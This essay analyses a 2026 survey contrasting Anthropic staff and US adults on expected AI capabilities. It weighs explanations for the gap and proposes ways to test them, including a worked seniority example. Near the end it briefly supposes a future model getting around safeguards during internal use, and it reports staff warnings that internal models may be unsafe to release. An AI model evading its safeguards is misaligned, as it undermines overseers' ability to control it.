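In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) describes the main results, and a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes and the average shares of work.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
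| Say AI cuts a task it suits to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers' hours |

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to reason similarly about what capable AI would do to jobs, and to disagree mainly about how capable it will be. A facilitator with both groups in a workshop could therefore start by asking participants what they have seen AI do, instead of debating economics.

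It won't be clear until 2030 which group is right. The groups differ by 52 percentage points on the Nobel question, so a mixed panel's overall answer would depend mostly on whom the organiser invited, as it did in the debate between sceptics and concerned experts.

### Why employees expect more

One explanation is that staff can use models the company has not released, and may be able to run them for longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates that a 36-hour research run inside a leading laboratory uses 31 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), compared with about 3 million for someone making full use of a $200-a-month subscription. If access explains the gap, staff know something that outsiders don't, and their estimates deserve more weight.

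The survey offers some evidence against this, since both groups had similar views of what AI could already do. But employees may have answered only about publicly available models and kept what they knew about others to themselves. They may also have watched several generations of models improve from inside the company, which could change their view of the future more than their view of the present.

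Selection could produce the same gap even if staff have no special knowledge. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to a company trying to build such AI, and would have given high estimates before they joined.

Colleagues also influence one another, because they read the same internal messages, share the same successes and hear the same leaders describe the future. In Google's prediction markets, employees who sat close together traded alike, and METR's unusually low answers suggest that what circulates inside an organisation can also push estimates down. If culture is the main cause, the 1,334 replies contain much less information than 1,334 independent replies would.

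Owning shares may also affect employees' estimates. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion. Employees who own shares have a reason to believe that its product will be important, and just as good a reason to believe that it will be safe. A financial stake could therefore help explain high estimates of what AI will do, but it should lower estimates of harm, so it can't explain why some employees are frightened.

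These explanations predict different things, and a company could test them fairly cheaply:

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| New employees before their first day, compared with the public | Selection |
| Employees with and without access to unreleased models | Access |
| The same new employees a year later, without such access | Culture |
| Outside testers with access but no shares, compared with staff who have both | Culture or money |

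Other factors would affect every comparison. The company probably gives early access to the people it trusts most, or to those who most want it. A year's news about AI would also affect everyone's answers. The company could solve the first problem by choosing at random who gets early access, and the second by asking the public the same questions again.

### Survey answers and public warnings

In September 2026, some Anthropic researchers publicly warned about the dangers of AI. Two months later, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most capable internal models could be released safely. According to Parekh, the report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

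Such statements come only from people who chose to issue a warning, so they don't show how common the worry is among staff. Two dozen sources could come from a workforce in which almost everyone is afraid or from one in which few are. In a survey, the organiser chooses whom to ask, asks everyone the same question and also counts the people who aren't worried. Warnings also usually lack a probability, a definition of the harm or a time frame.

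Warnings from staff can still reveal dangers that the surveys didn't ask about, and they are probably sincere, because people who speak up may face consequences at work. An employee who told Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to replace a researcher within three months could also believe, without contradiction, that a later model was too dangerous to release. A company that hears a warning should turn it into a precise question and ask a random sample of its staff in private.

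Privacy may be difficult in practice. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire about how employees use AI, begins with a field for the respondent's name. Collecting names does little harm when employees are reporting what share of their work involves Claude, but it could do a lot of harm when they are asked whether the company's most valuable product might kill people.

### Are senior employees more worried?

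One researcher has remarked that more senior employees are more concerned. If this is true, and the reason is that they know more, including junior staff in a workshop could dilute the best-informed estimates. But the remark is one person's impression of their colleagues, and what the researcher noticed has other possible explanations.

Senior people may simply find it safer to speak, in which case junior staff are just as worried and say less. The researcher may also know mostly senior people who work on safety. And senior employees tend to have joined earlier, when a larger share of recruits may have come because they feared AI. In the invented company below, rank has no effect on how worried people are:

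| | Senior staff | Junior staff |
|---|---|---|
| Joined early (50% are worried) | 80 people | 20 people |
| Joined recently (20% are worried) | 20 people | 80 people |
| Share of all who are worried | 44% | 26% |

Seniority doesn't make people worry, as comparing senior and junior staff who joined in the same year would show. Comparing only the totals would give the false impression that it does.

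Testing whether senior and junior staff differ in how worried they are would take far more people than the surveys about replacing researchers included. If 40% of senior staff and 25% of junior staff were worried, a company would have to ask about 150 people of each rank to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's survey about expectations had 1,334 respondents, which is enough if enough of them were senior. The company would also need to know when people joined, what team they are on and which models they can use. The *Claude at Work Survey* already asks about the first two, as well as how many people someone manages. An outside researcher could link these details to the answers so that managers never see who said what.

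Even a clear result would show only that senior staff are more worried, not that they have better reasons. To test whether they do, the researcher could add questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how often the next model will get around a safeguard during its first month of internal use. If senior employees forecast these outcomes better than junior employees with the same access, their concern deserves extra weight. Otherwise, the company should ask them what they have seen that the others haven't.
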